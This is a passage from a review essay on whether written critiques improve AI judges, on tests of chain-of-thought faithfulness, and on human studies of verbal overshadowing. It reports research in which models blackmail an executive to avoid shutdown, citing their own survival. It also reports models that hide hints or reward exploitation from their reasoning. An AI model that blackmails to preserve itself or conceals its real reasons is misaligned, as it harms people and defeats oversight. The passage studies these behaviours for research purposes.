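The plain generative judge did worse than the scalar one on familiar pairs and better on unfamiliar ones. This is the pattern expected from regularization, but the judge wrote no reasoning that could have acted as a regularizer. Wang, Gan and colleagues suggest that the scalar model overfits because its training signal is direct, while a judge reading an instruction and two answers together has a harder and noisier task. Seeing the answers side by side may also have helped.

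GRAM, the strongest judge in the table, also outputs a single token. Its training has an extra first phase, in which it practices writing two answers to each prompt without learning which one people preferred. In the second phase it learns the preferences, but with a target of 90% for the correct letter instead of 100%. If d is the difference between the model's internal scores for the correct and the incorrect letter, the loss becomes

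−log σ(d) + 0.1 d.

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as d grows. The second rises with d, so the total is lowest at d = 2.2, where the model is 90% confident. This regularization uses no words, and on its own it raised the plain generative judge's RewardBench score by only 0.7 points, so most of GRAM's improvement probably depended on the first phase.

The scalar judge with an auxiliary target scored highest on familiar pairs, and its RewardBench score also improved. But adding the auxiliary target to a smaller, three-billion-parameter model lowered both scores.

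### Short critiques and long reasoning

How much a judge writes may matter more than whether it writes. In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on 6,000 preference pairs to write different kinds of text. One judge learned from people's explanations of their preferences. Others learned from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, which supplied both short critiques and long reasoning. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small errors and ignores style.

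| Judge | Familiar pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 75.6% | 78.1% | 68.3% |
| Short critiques learned from people | 81.0% | 80.8% | 67.8% |
| Short critiques learned from QwQ | 76.1% | 78.3% | 67.5% |
| Long reasoning learned from QwQ | 74.9% | 85.4% | 75.2% |
| Long reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 81.5% | 86.4% | 75.1% |

The critiques learned from people gave the judge its largest advantage on familiar pairs and none on RM-Bench. Regularization should produce the opposite pattern. The explanations may have taught the judge what this particular group valued.

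Long reasoning helped much more on unfamiliar pairs than on familiar ones. Knowledge from the teacher, QwQ, can't be the whole reason, because the judge that wrote short critiques had the same teacher and did no better than the scalar model. Reinforcement learning doesn't explain the difference either, because it mainly improved accuracy on familiar pairs. The extra sequential computation is a more likely cause. On RM-Bench, the final judge beat the scalar model by 13 points in mathematics and by less than one point in code.

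Voting was a poor substitute for longer reasoning. Taking a majority vote over 16 of the short critiques learned from people raised the score by one point on RewardBench and 0.3 points on RM-Bench.

Hong and colleagues attribute the scalar model's weakness on familiar pairs to the small training set. This fits the prediction that a restriction helps most when data are scarce. However, they had removed every training pair that QwQ misjudged in all ten attempts, which may have favored judges that reason.

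### Giving a scalar model a critique to read

A judge can also write a critique and still output a number. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, built one called LatentRM from two copies of a language model with four billion parameters. The first copy writes a critique z of the candidate answers x. The second reads the answers and the critique and gives each answer a scalar score. Both copies learn by maximizing the average, over critiques, of

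log p(y | x, z),

where p(y | x, z) is the probability that the scores give to the correct ranking y.

During training, the first copy writes eight critiques for each prompt and learns to favor those that do better than average. Suppose it wrote only two, and the scoring copy gave the correct ranking a probability of 80% after one and 50% after the other. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.22 and −0.69, with an average of −0.46, so the first critique becomes more likely and the second less likely. A critique can state the wrong score and still earn a reward if its contents help the scoring copy find the correct ranking.

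Lee and colleagues compared LatentRM with a purely scalar judge, a judge that wrote critiques and scores as text, and a two-part judge whose critic was rewarded for its own written scores. They measured performance on familiar data with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the true ranking. PPE is a set of hard problems in mathematics, science, coding and instruction following.

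| Judge | Familiar data (tau) | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Critique and written scores, before training | 0.497 | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Critique and written scores, after training | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Critique and scalar scores, separate rewards | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

The trained judge that writes critiques scored lower than the scalar judge on familiar data and on PPE, but higher on RM-Bench. Within PPE, it scored almost ten points higher in mathematics and almost twelve lower on following instructions. Whether the data are familiar therefore doesn't determine which judge does better.

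The writer probably did worse than the scalar judge on familiar data because it had to state its scores as text. Writing critiques was evidently not the cause, since the two-part judges also wrote them and did better than the scalar judge on that data. It is harder to tell how much the critiques helped, because the scalar judge saw each answer alone and used far less computation. All these results come from a single training run.

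The best sign that critiques reduce reliance on accidental patterns comes from the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favors the wrong answer. The scalar judge's accuracy fell from 86.7% on the easy part to 61.6% on the hard part, while the accuracy of the judge trained to write critiques fell only from 86.2% to 75.9%. The theory of a language bottleneck doesn't predict this smaller drop, because length and formatting are easy to put into words. More likely, writing a critique makes the judge check the content.

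On familiar safety questions, the scalar judge was the best of all, with a tau of 0.929 compared with 0.850 for LatentRM.

Using a judge to train a chatbot exposes the judge to unfamiliar cases, since the chatbot learns to write whatever scores well. A foundation whose applicants learn what its judge rewards would face a similar problem. Lee and colleagues trained one chatbot with each judge and had a separate model compare their answers, correcting for length. LatentRM's chatbot won 58.5% of comparisons with the scalar judge's chatbot, but only 51.5% with the chatbot trained by the judge that writes critiques. LatentRM's chatbot also won 56.9% of comparisons with the chatbot as it was before this training, so training with the scalar judge seems to have made the chatbot slightly worse.

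### Judges that think before a verdict

Many people use ordinary language models as judges, without training them on preferences. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the four-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by about 10.5 points. They also tried other ways to improve the judge with thinking off.

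| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| Several immediate verdicts combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| Immediate verdict with a written rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| Immediate verdict with a reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Combining several immediate verdicts gained about one point, even though it took three times the computation of one verdict and more than thinking took. Thinking must therefore have helped because of how it used the extra computation rather than how much it used, as it does in mathematics. On safety, where the right verdict depends on a policy, a rubric stating the policy worked better than thinking. The rubric and the reference answer, which came from a stronger model, both added knowledge.

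Thinking also made the verdicts more stable. When the researchers had another model make the worse answer longer, the judge's consistency was 73.9% without thinking and 83.5% with it. With thinking, the judge changed its verdicts less often after reading that 90% of people favored one answer.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found that the gains from thinking before judging depend on the task. They compared the verdicts that Qwen3 models of three sizes gave after thinking with those they gave immediately, on three benchmarks. Thinking helped most in mathematics and coding, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. It also helped less with larger models, whose immediate verdicts were already better.

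In individual cases, they found that thinking was redundant when the better answer was obvious on the surface, and harmful when the judge started to weigh irrelevant considerations. Their system therefore decides for each case whether the judge should think, within a fixed budget. The foundation could likewise have its judge think about whether a proposed experiment can distinguish two hypotheses, but not about which of two clear summaries reads better.

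### Preferences that a stated score leaves out

Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Suppose it gives proposal A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and proposal B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5. If it writes the most likely score, both proposals get a 7. Averaging the scores weighted by their probabilities gives A 7.4 and B 6.2, so A ranks higher.

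*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on four models. When GPT-4o scored answers immediately on a scale from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs. The averages of its score distributions identified the better answer in 72% of these ties, so the judge had preferences that didn't show in its stated scores.

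When a judge model reasons before scoring, the probabilities it assigns to the possible scores become less informative. Reasoning first narrowed the average spread of GPT-4o's scores from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the judge has written an argument for a 7, it gives almost all the probability to 7. With averaged scores, judges that didn't reason first did better than those that did in 30 of 40 comparisons. A small Llama model got 79.3% of RewardBench pairs right without reasoning and 72.7% with it.

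When the judge had to name the better answer instead of scoring each one, however, reasoning usually helped the smaller models. It raised the Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench from 68.6% to 74.2%. Wang, Zhang and Choi think comparing two answers demands more of a judge, so the value of the reasoning can outweigh the lost spread. They asked only for brief explanations and tested no models trained to reason at length, so their findings don't contradict the large gains with Qwen3.

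This loss could also explain why voting over critiques sometimes helps. A set of 32 critiques that disagree can restore some of the uncertainty the judge loses when a single critique commits it to one line of argument. The foundation could test this by comparing its judge's average score over many separately written critiques with the average of the scores it gives without writing one.

### Judges swayed by another model's reasoning

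A critique can mislead a judge if fluent reasoning makes a wrong answer look right. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested this with 500 factual questions answered by Qwen3-8B, which got 23.2% right. Judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with the model's reasoning, and gave an immediate verdict. The table gives error rates calculated from the published results.

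| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The reasoning led the weakest judge in the table to accept most of the wrong answers. For example, when asked who the girl in a Green Day music video was, Qwen3-8B placed the song on the wrong album, expressed doubt, and then settled on the wrong name. Weak judges accepted that name after reading the reasoning.

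The stronger judges became more suspicious after reading the reasoning, which improved their accuracy because most answers were wrong. Claude's verdicts were correct 75.8% of the time without the reasoning and 84.0% with it, but Claude also rejected almost half of the correct answers. A judge that rejected everything would have been right 76.8% of the time. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge, including the stronger ones, accepted more answers after reading the reasoning.

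A judge that accepts almost every answer can score well on a test where most answers are correct. On school mathematics problems, where 94% of the answers were correct, the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%. But the model accepted 99% of the answers, so it had barely learned to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Tu and colleagues then inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%, although the answers hadn't changed and 44.8% of those in the sample were correct. The same statements usually had a smaller effect at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-8B accepted even fewer answers when all four statements were false, but more false statements didn't consistently lower acceptance across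 the judges.

The judges in these experiments wrote no reasoning of their own, so the results don't show how much a judge's own critique can mislead it. But research proposals usually include a fluent argument that they will succeed. The foundation could have its judge assess each proposal with and without that argument, then use known project outcomes to check whether the argument helps the judge identify good projects or only makes it approve more of them.

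## Tests of whether the written reasoning carries the decision

A critique can improve a verdict only if the verdict depends on the critique. Suppose the foundation's judge sees a famous laboratory's name on proposal A and then writes three paragraphs about A's strong controls. The judge may have chosen A as soon as it saw the name, in which case the paragraphs didn't affect the verdict and can't have acted as regularization. Or the name may have led the judge to look for strengths in A, and the strengths it wrote down may then have led it to choose A.

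Either way, the critique leaves out the laboratory's name, so its faithfulness is low. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the decision. Whether the decision depends on the text is a separate question that requires different experiments.

### Planting a hint

To measure faithfulness, researchers need to know what influenced an answer, so they introduce an influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

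Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added cues such as an expert's supposed opinion to hard reasoning questions. The cues changed models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

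Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and similar hints. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the option that the hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size.

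The table compares Claude's judgments with those of a second procedure, which searched the reasoning for telltale words such as "professor" and had three other language models vote on the cases where it found none.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favors this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
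| The question's metadata lists it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key lists it | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A text that mentions the professor but argues for the same option on other grounds would pass the word search but might fail Claude's test, which probably explains much of the 43-point gap. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by Claude's judgments and first by the other procedure, although Young maintains that the models' relative rankings are stable across the two. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in this study, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, different criteria and possible updates to the model, so these percentages are hard to compare across studies.

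Chance also affects them, because a model sometimes changes its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. In those cases, reasoning that doesn't mention the hint omits nothing. Young's sixth hint added no text and only moved the target option to the top of the list. Models switched to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%. The hint about the model's earlier choice produced 650 switches in the same number of runs. If chance alone accounts for about 186 of those, more than a quarter were unrelated to the hint.

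A reader who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint. The word search found signs of it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression. But the prompt asked the models only to select an option, so many answers may have been too short to mention anything else.

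The newer model acknowledged hints more often in both model families where Young could compare generations. But OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability, the degree to which a reader of the reasoning can detect what a model is doing, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Hints are artificial, so a model might be more faithful without them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested this with pairs of opposite questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2026, first released in 2025). For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly said no, explaining that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often said no again, this time arguing that "south of"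 means little for places on different continents.

The researchers asked 15 models 4,834 such pairs of questions and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general leaning toward "yes" or "no" on similar questions. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking.

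Claude's low rate here is compatible with its 25% acknowledgement rate for hints, because the two studies counted different cases. Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including the many on which a model had no strong leaning that its reasoning could have left out. The criteria Arcuschin and colleagues used also miss weaker biases.

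These contradictions don't prove that the model chose its answer first. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change in wording may lead a model to recall different facts and so reach a different answer, in which case the answer would still depend on the written reasoning. But they also found that the model's internal activity partly revealed the bias before the reasoning began. The foundation could test its judge for similar contradictions by asking whether A is more promising than B and, separately, whether B is more promising than A. If the judge says no both times and applies a different standard each time, its critiques are a poor guide to its reasons.

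### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing the reasoning and letting the model continue from there. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, cutting the reasoning short in some tests and inserting mistakes in others. If the model gives the same answer after two sentences as after twenty, the last eighteen probably didn't determine it. If researchers insert the false claim that proposal A has no control group and the foundation's judge still praises A's controls, the judge isn't relying on that claim.

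They also paraphrased the reasoning. If the answer changes when the meaning stays the same, the exact wording may have carried information beyond its meaning, much as concept scores can leak information. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues found the reasoning's influence varied substantially from task to task.

When researchers insert a mistake into a model's written reasoning but leave the question visible, an unchanged answer is hard to interpret. The model may ignore its written reasoning in general, or it may have used the question to correct the mistake. A changed answer is better evidence that the model depends on the reasoning, although badly damaged text can also confuse a model that would have answered correctly without it.

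### Dots in place of words

Researchers can also replace the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots, to see whether extra computation is enough without the words. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) write in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with such filler than when they answered immediately. They then looked for tasks on which filler would help.

"Let's Think Dot by Dot" trained a small network to detect whether any three numbers in a list have digits that add up to a multiple of ten in each position. In the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three numbers qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal ten. With 12 three-digit numbers, the network got 100% right when it had dots before its answer and 66%, close to chance, without them. On a second puzzle, the scores were 93.6% with dots, 95.1% with written steps and 78.7% with neither.

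The dots helped because the puzzle splits into parts that the network can work on at the same time. At each dot, the network can add one pair of numbers and check whether a third completes the set. Dots don't record results, so they can't replace reasoning in which each step depends on earlier results.

The network also had to learn how to use the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, it did no better than without them. It succeeded when half its training examples spelled out the sums of the pairs. Examples in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they do in most human reasoning, didn't teach it to use the dots.

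Newer models can benefit from filler without this special training. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's accuracy at adding two facts from 27.3% to 35.6%, and 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's from 21.1% to 24.1%. This filler came between the question and the answer, and filler placed before the question didn't help. *Think Fast* had found practically no effect in frontier models, so the benefit seems to depend on the task.

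These results show that a model can do useful work that does not appear in its text. The foundation could therefore compare its judge's verdicts after writing critiques with its verdicts after filler of the same length. If the verdicts were just as good with filler, the content of the critiques could not be what improved them.

### Restarting the reasoning from a chosen sentence

A weakness of inserting mistakes or handwritten sentences is that the model would never have written them itself. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Thought Branches* by resampling. They keep the reasoning up to a chosen point, have the model write many new continuations, and compare the answers when a given idea appears with the answers when it doesn't.

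One experiment used a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the models' reasoning. Handwritten sentences barely changed how often the models blackmailed him. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some stopped the blackmail entirely. An experimenter who tried only handwritten sentences could have concluded that the reasoning hardly mattered.

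Models sometimes gave reasons for the blackmail that had little effect on the decision. Their reasoning included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Because models often restate an idea after someone deletes it, Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared. Statements about survival disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision. Removing sentences that planned the threatening email had a larger effect.

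#### Why silence about a hint doesn't make the text idle

Macar and colleagues used a variation of this method to study how a hint affects the answer when the reasoning doesn't mention it. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint clearly worked, they picked a reasoning text that ended with the hinted answer but didn't mention the professor. They cut each text after its first sentence, its second sentence, and so on. They pasted each shortened text below the same question without the hint and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times.

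When reasoning written with a hint was pasted into a prompt without the hint, the model chose the hinted answer more often as it received more of the text, so the text affected its answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The hint had influenced which facts the model recalled and whether it reconsidered them. For instance, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint.

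The later pieces of text may state the hinted answer almost outright, so the gradual rise over the earlier pieces is better evidence. The test shows only that the text was enough to sway the model, and the hint may also have affected the original answer directly. Still, the test shows that we can't conclude from a missing hint that the reasoning played no part in the decision.

Something similar happened when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting different ethnicities and genders. Models almost never mention such differences in their reasoning. Macar and colleagues compared decisions for names suggesting a Black woman with those for names suggesting a White man, and found that the kinds of sentence in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the difference on average. That figure comes from a statistical model rather than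 an experiment on the sentences, and the model was significant for five of the eight résumés.

This is discouraging for the regularization argument, because a verdict may depend on the critique and the critique may still pass along the accidental cue it should have blocked.

### Text the model needs and text it adds afterwards

Written reasoning is most likely to carry the decision when the model can't reach the answer without it. Viteri and colleagues trained a model to add 15 numbers by writing out running totals, such as 6 + 89 = 95 and then 95 + 38 = 133. When they replaced a fifth of the characters in this text at random, about half of the model's correct answers became wrong, even in the version that still had access to the original numbers. Each total depends on the one before it, so the model needed the text to keep track of the running total.

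By contrast, when the model can answer a question in one pass, any reasoning it writes may only justify a choice it has already made. That justification can still be accurate. For example, a model that recognizes a spider immediately may write that the animal has eight legs and spins webs, which is true but wasn't needed to reach the answer.

Most research judgments probably fall between these extremes. The foundation could get an immediate verdict on each pair and compare it with the verdict given after a critique. If the two agree, the decision may have already been made before the critique was written. If they differ, writing the critique changed the verdict, and resampling could help show which sentences were responsible.

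### Training the text to suffice

All these tests look for dependence in models that could have ignored their text. Viteri and colleagues instead train a model to answer with the question removed, so the text has to contain enough for the answer. They reward each piece of reasoning by

ln π(answer | new reasoning) − ln π′(answer | original model's reasoning),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the correct answer and π′ is the probability that an untouched copy gives to it after reading its own reasoning. If the probability rises from 10% to 40%, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.4. A penalty for drifting from the original model's language discourages private codes.

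Before training, when the model added 15 numbers, it listed them and then stated a total, which was right only 1% of the time. After training, it wrote out the running totals and got 98% right.

Averaged over five sets of problems, the model still got fewer right from its reasoning alone (66.6%) than a version that could also see the question (70.2%). On the sums, the reasoning-only version did one percentage point better, which is too little to suggest that the restriction helped. The models were tested on the kinds of problem they had trained on, where a bottleneck can help least, and the researchers didn't compare accuracy on problems from a different source.

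The reasoning-only version depended more on its written reasoning. Corrupting the reasoning lowered its accuracy on science questions by 25 points more than it lowered the other version's, averaged over several kinds of corruption. On MMLU, a broad exam, the difference was only about four points. A larger drop is expected because the reasoning-only version has nothing else to read.

Viteri and colleagues say their method makes the text sufficient for the answer but doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because the model could still settle on an answer and then justify it.

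### Words inside the model

A model's decision may depend on verbal concepts even when it writes nothing. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside several Claude models for patterns of activity that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They calculated

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h],

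where h is the activity at one layer, h_final is the activity at the last layer, from which the model picks its words, and E is an average over later positions and a thousand prompts. This average links each word in the vocabulary to a pattern at each layer. The averaging matters because it picks out concepts that the model could put into words in many contexts, and not only those it is about to say.

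For example, when Claude completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

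The researchers also checked whether these word-linked patterns matter more than the rest of the model's activity. They used another method to identify the model's full representation of each middle step, then split it into a part made of word-linked patterns and a remainder. The word-linked part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variation in that representation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the word-linked patterns fixed.

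Other tasks didn't depend on these patterns. The researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the language was French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), removing the most active word-linked patterns reduced multi-step reasoning to almost nothing, but the model still answered multiple-choice questions and classified sentiment roughly as well as before.

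This resembles a language bottleneck within the model, at least for some kinds of reasoning. A test of the written text alone wouldn't detect it, and a judge that answers "A" immediately may therefore have already used concepts such as "feasible" or "derivative". But the method can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and many of the replacements failed, so some intermediate steps may take a form that it misses. The researchers also didn't test judgments of research, which might depend on these patterns, as naming an author does, or bypass them, as continuing a passage does.

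To change behavior through these patterns, the researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior then improved in conversations without interruptions, and the internal patterns for words such as "honest" became active. Removing those patterns largely reversed the improvement. As with auxiliary targets, learning to write the words affected decisions in which the model didn't write them. The foundation could try this by training its judge to explain verdicts only on request, then measuring its accuracy on pairs where nobody asks for an explanation.

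## Experiments on people asked to explain their judgments

Psychologists were studying whether putting a judgment into words improves it long before anyone trained a model to write critiques. In a typical experiment, some participants describe what they saw or give reasons for their opinions, while others do an unrelated task or just think. Then everyone makes the same judgment. Describing or explaining made judgments worse in some of these experiments and better in others. Both results are directly relevant to the foundation if its reviewers are people.

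### Describing a face

In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Half of the participants then wrote a description of the robber, and half did an unrelated writing task. Those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a photo lineup. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing. Later studies usually found a smaller effect, and a 2001 meta-analysis put it at about 12 points. Even that may have been too high, because the published studies contained more statistically significant results than such small samples should produce.

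Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) settled much of this in *Registered Replication Report*. With Schooler's help, 31 laboratories repeated the experiment with the original video and lineup. Participants watched the 44-second video, then spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals. After 20 minutes on a crossword puzzle, they saw eight faces and had to choose one or say the robber wasn't there.

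The organizers had meant to put the puzzle before the description, as in the first of the 1990 studies, but the new instructions reversed the order by mistake. After one laboratory noticed, 22 laboratories ran the experiment again in the intended order. The mistake was useful because the two rounds used the same materials and differed in little except timing.

| When participants wrote the description | Effect on correct choices, 1990 | Effect in the replication (95% interval) |
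|---|---|---|
| Right after the video, well before the lineup | −22 points | −4.0 points (−7.2 to −0.9) |
| 20 minutes after the video, right before the lineup | −25 points | −16.3 points (−20.5 to −12.1) |

All 22 laboratories found that giving a description right before the lineup worsened performance on the lineup. When the description came right after the video, the effect was too small for any single laboratory to distinguish from zero and appeared only when the researchers combined the results.

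Changing the order changed both the delay between the video and the description and the delay between the description and the lineup, so it isn't clear which one matters. If the harm comes from describing someone just before trying to recognize him, it should rarely affect real investigations, because witnesses don't usually describe a suspect immediately before a lineup. If it comes from describing a face after the memory has started to fade, it could affect most investigations.

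It also isn't clear that writing the description damaged anyone's memory. The robber was always in the lineup, so "not present" was always a wrong answer. Among participants who answered wrongly, those who had described the robber were more likely than those who had listed capitals to say "not present" instead of picking an innocent face, by 12 points in one round and 15 in the other. Writing the description may have made people more reluctant to choose. In a lineup without the robber, this reluctance would have protected innocent people, and the describers might have done better than the other group. Alogna and colleagues recommend further studies that include such lineups. The same problem arose with the AI judges that became more suspicious after reading another model's reasoning.

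### Giving reasons for a preference

A foundation usually wants reasons rather than just a description, and the best-known evidence that giving reasons can make judgments worse comes from Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991). In that study, 49 college students tasted five strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for the students who wrote about their majors and 0.11 for those who wrote about the jams.

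Wilson and Schooler think that people who look for reasons find ones that are easy to state, such as how chunky a jam is, and then base their opinion on them. Those reasons may have had little to do with their first reaction. At the foundation, a reviewer with a sound but vague doubt about a proposal might look for a reason, find only that the budget looks tidy, and end up in favor.

The second study was closer to a reviewer's work. In it, 243 students received detailed information about nine psychology courses. One group just read it, another wrote down reasons for and against taking each course, and a third rated every piece of information by how much it made them want to take the course. The standard of quality was the opinion of students who had already taken the courses.

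Both kinds of reflection moved choices away from that standard, but AcaWiki's summary of *Thinking Too Much* reports that giving reasons had a weaker effect than rating every item. The students who gave reasons were less likely than the readers to register for the good courses, although their ratings of the courses did not differ significantly from the readers' ratings.

Wilson and Schooler found that rating many attributes made people distinguish less between the alternatives, perhaps because it led them to give unimportant facts too much weight. Suppose teaching quality deserves 80% of the weight in choosing a course, and the time of day 20%. Course A scores 9 for teaching and 3 for its time, and course B scores 5 and 7. With the proper weights, A gets 7.8 and B gets 5.4. With equal weights, both get 6. The foundation's scoring form could cause the same problem, although the students had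 to judge the weights for themselves, and a formula fitted to past results could restore the proper ones.

#### How far to trust the jam study

This famous result comes from only 49 students. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an excerpt from a book by the psychologists Newell and Shanks, points out other weaknesses. Most students tasted all five jams before they gave any reasons, so they had to remember five similar tastes. In an early version of the experiment, five students gave their reasons right after each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts'. This suggests that memory was part of the problem, though five people are too few to prove it. The students' ratings also closely matched their written reasons, possibly because they expected the researchers to check whether the two agreed.

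Another difficulty is that students mostly lack the words trained tasters have for fine distinctions between jams. The result may therefore not apply to experienced reviewers, who have spent years arguing about experiments.

The jam study is often cited alongside the stronger claim that people make better complex decisions when they are distracted and leave the problem to unconscious thought. In an early experiment on choosing a car based on 40 facts, 60% of distracted participants chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who deliberated. Newell and Shanks report that many researchers, including themselves, could not reproduce this result. In a replication with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether they deliberated, were distracted or answered at once. This removes one popular explanation for the jam study but doesn't refute the study itself, because the replication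 tested distraction and not written reasons.

A change of mind is not necessarily for the worse, either. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that opinions formed after thinking about reasons might be better informed and less impulsive. Their argument that such thinking does harm assumes that people often form satisfactory preferences without it. That is plausible for jam, but the foundation doesn't know whether it is true for research proposals. If reviewers' first reactions mostly follow the fame of the laboratory, moving away from them would be an improvement.

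### Explaining in order to learn

The evidence of benefit comes mainly from education, where researchers prompt students to explain a text or a solved problem to themselves and then test what they learned. *Inducing Self-Explanation* (Bisra, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 69 comparisons from 64 reports. Prompted students scored an average of 0.55 standard deviations higher than unprompted students. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted student would outscore about 71% of unprompted students.

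The kind of prompt seems to matter. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists the results of the meta-analysis by type:

| What the prompt asked for | Average gain (standard deviations) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualize the material | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explain it | 0.68 | 12 |
| Justify something | 0.42 | 20 |
| Justify it for another person | 0.43 | 8 |
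| Reflect on one's own understanding | 0.19 | 3 |

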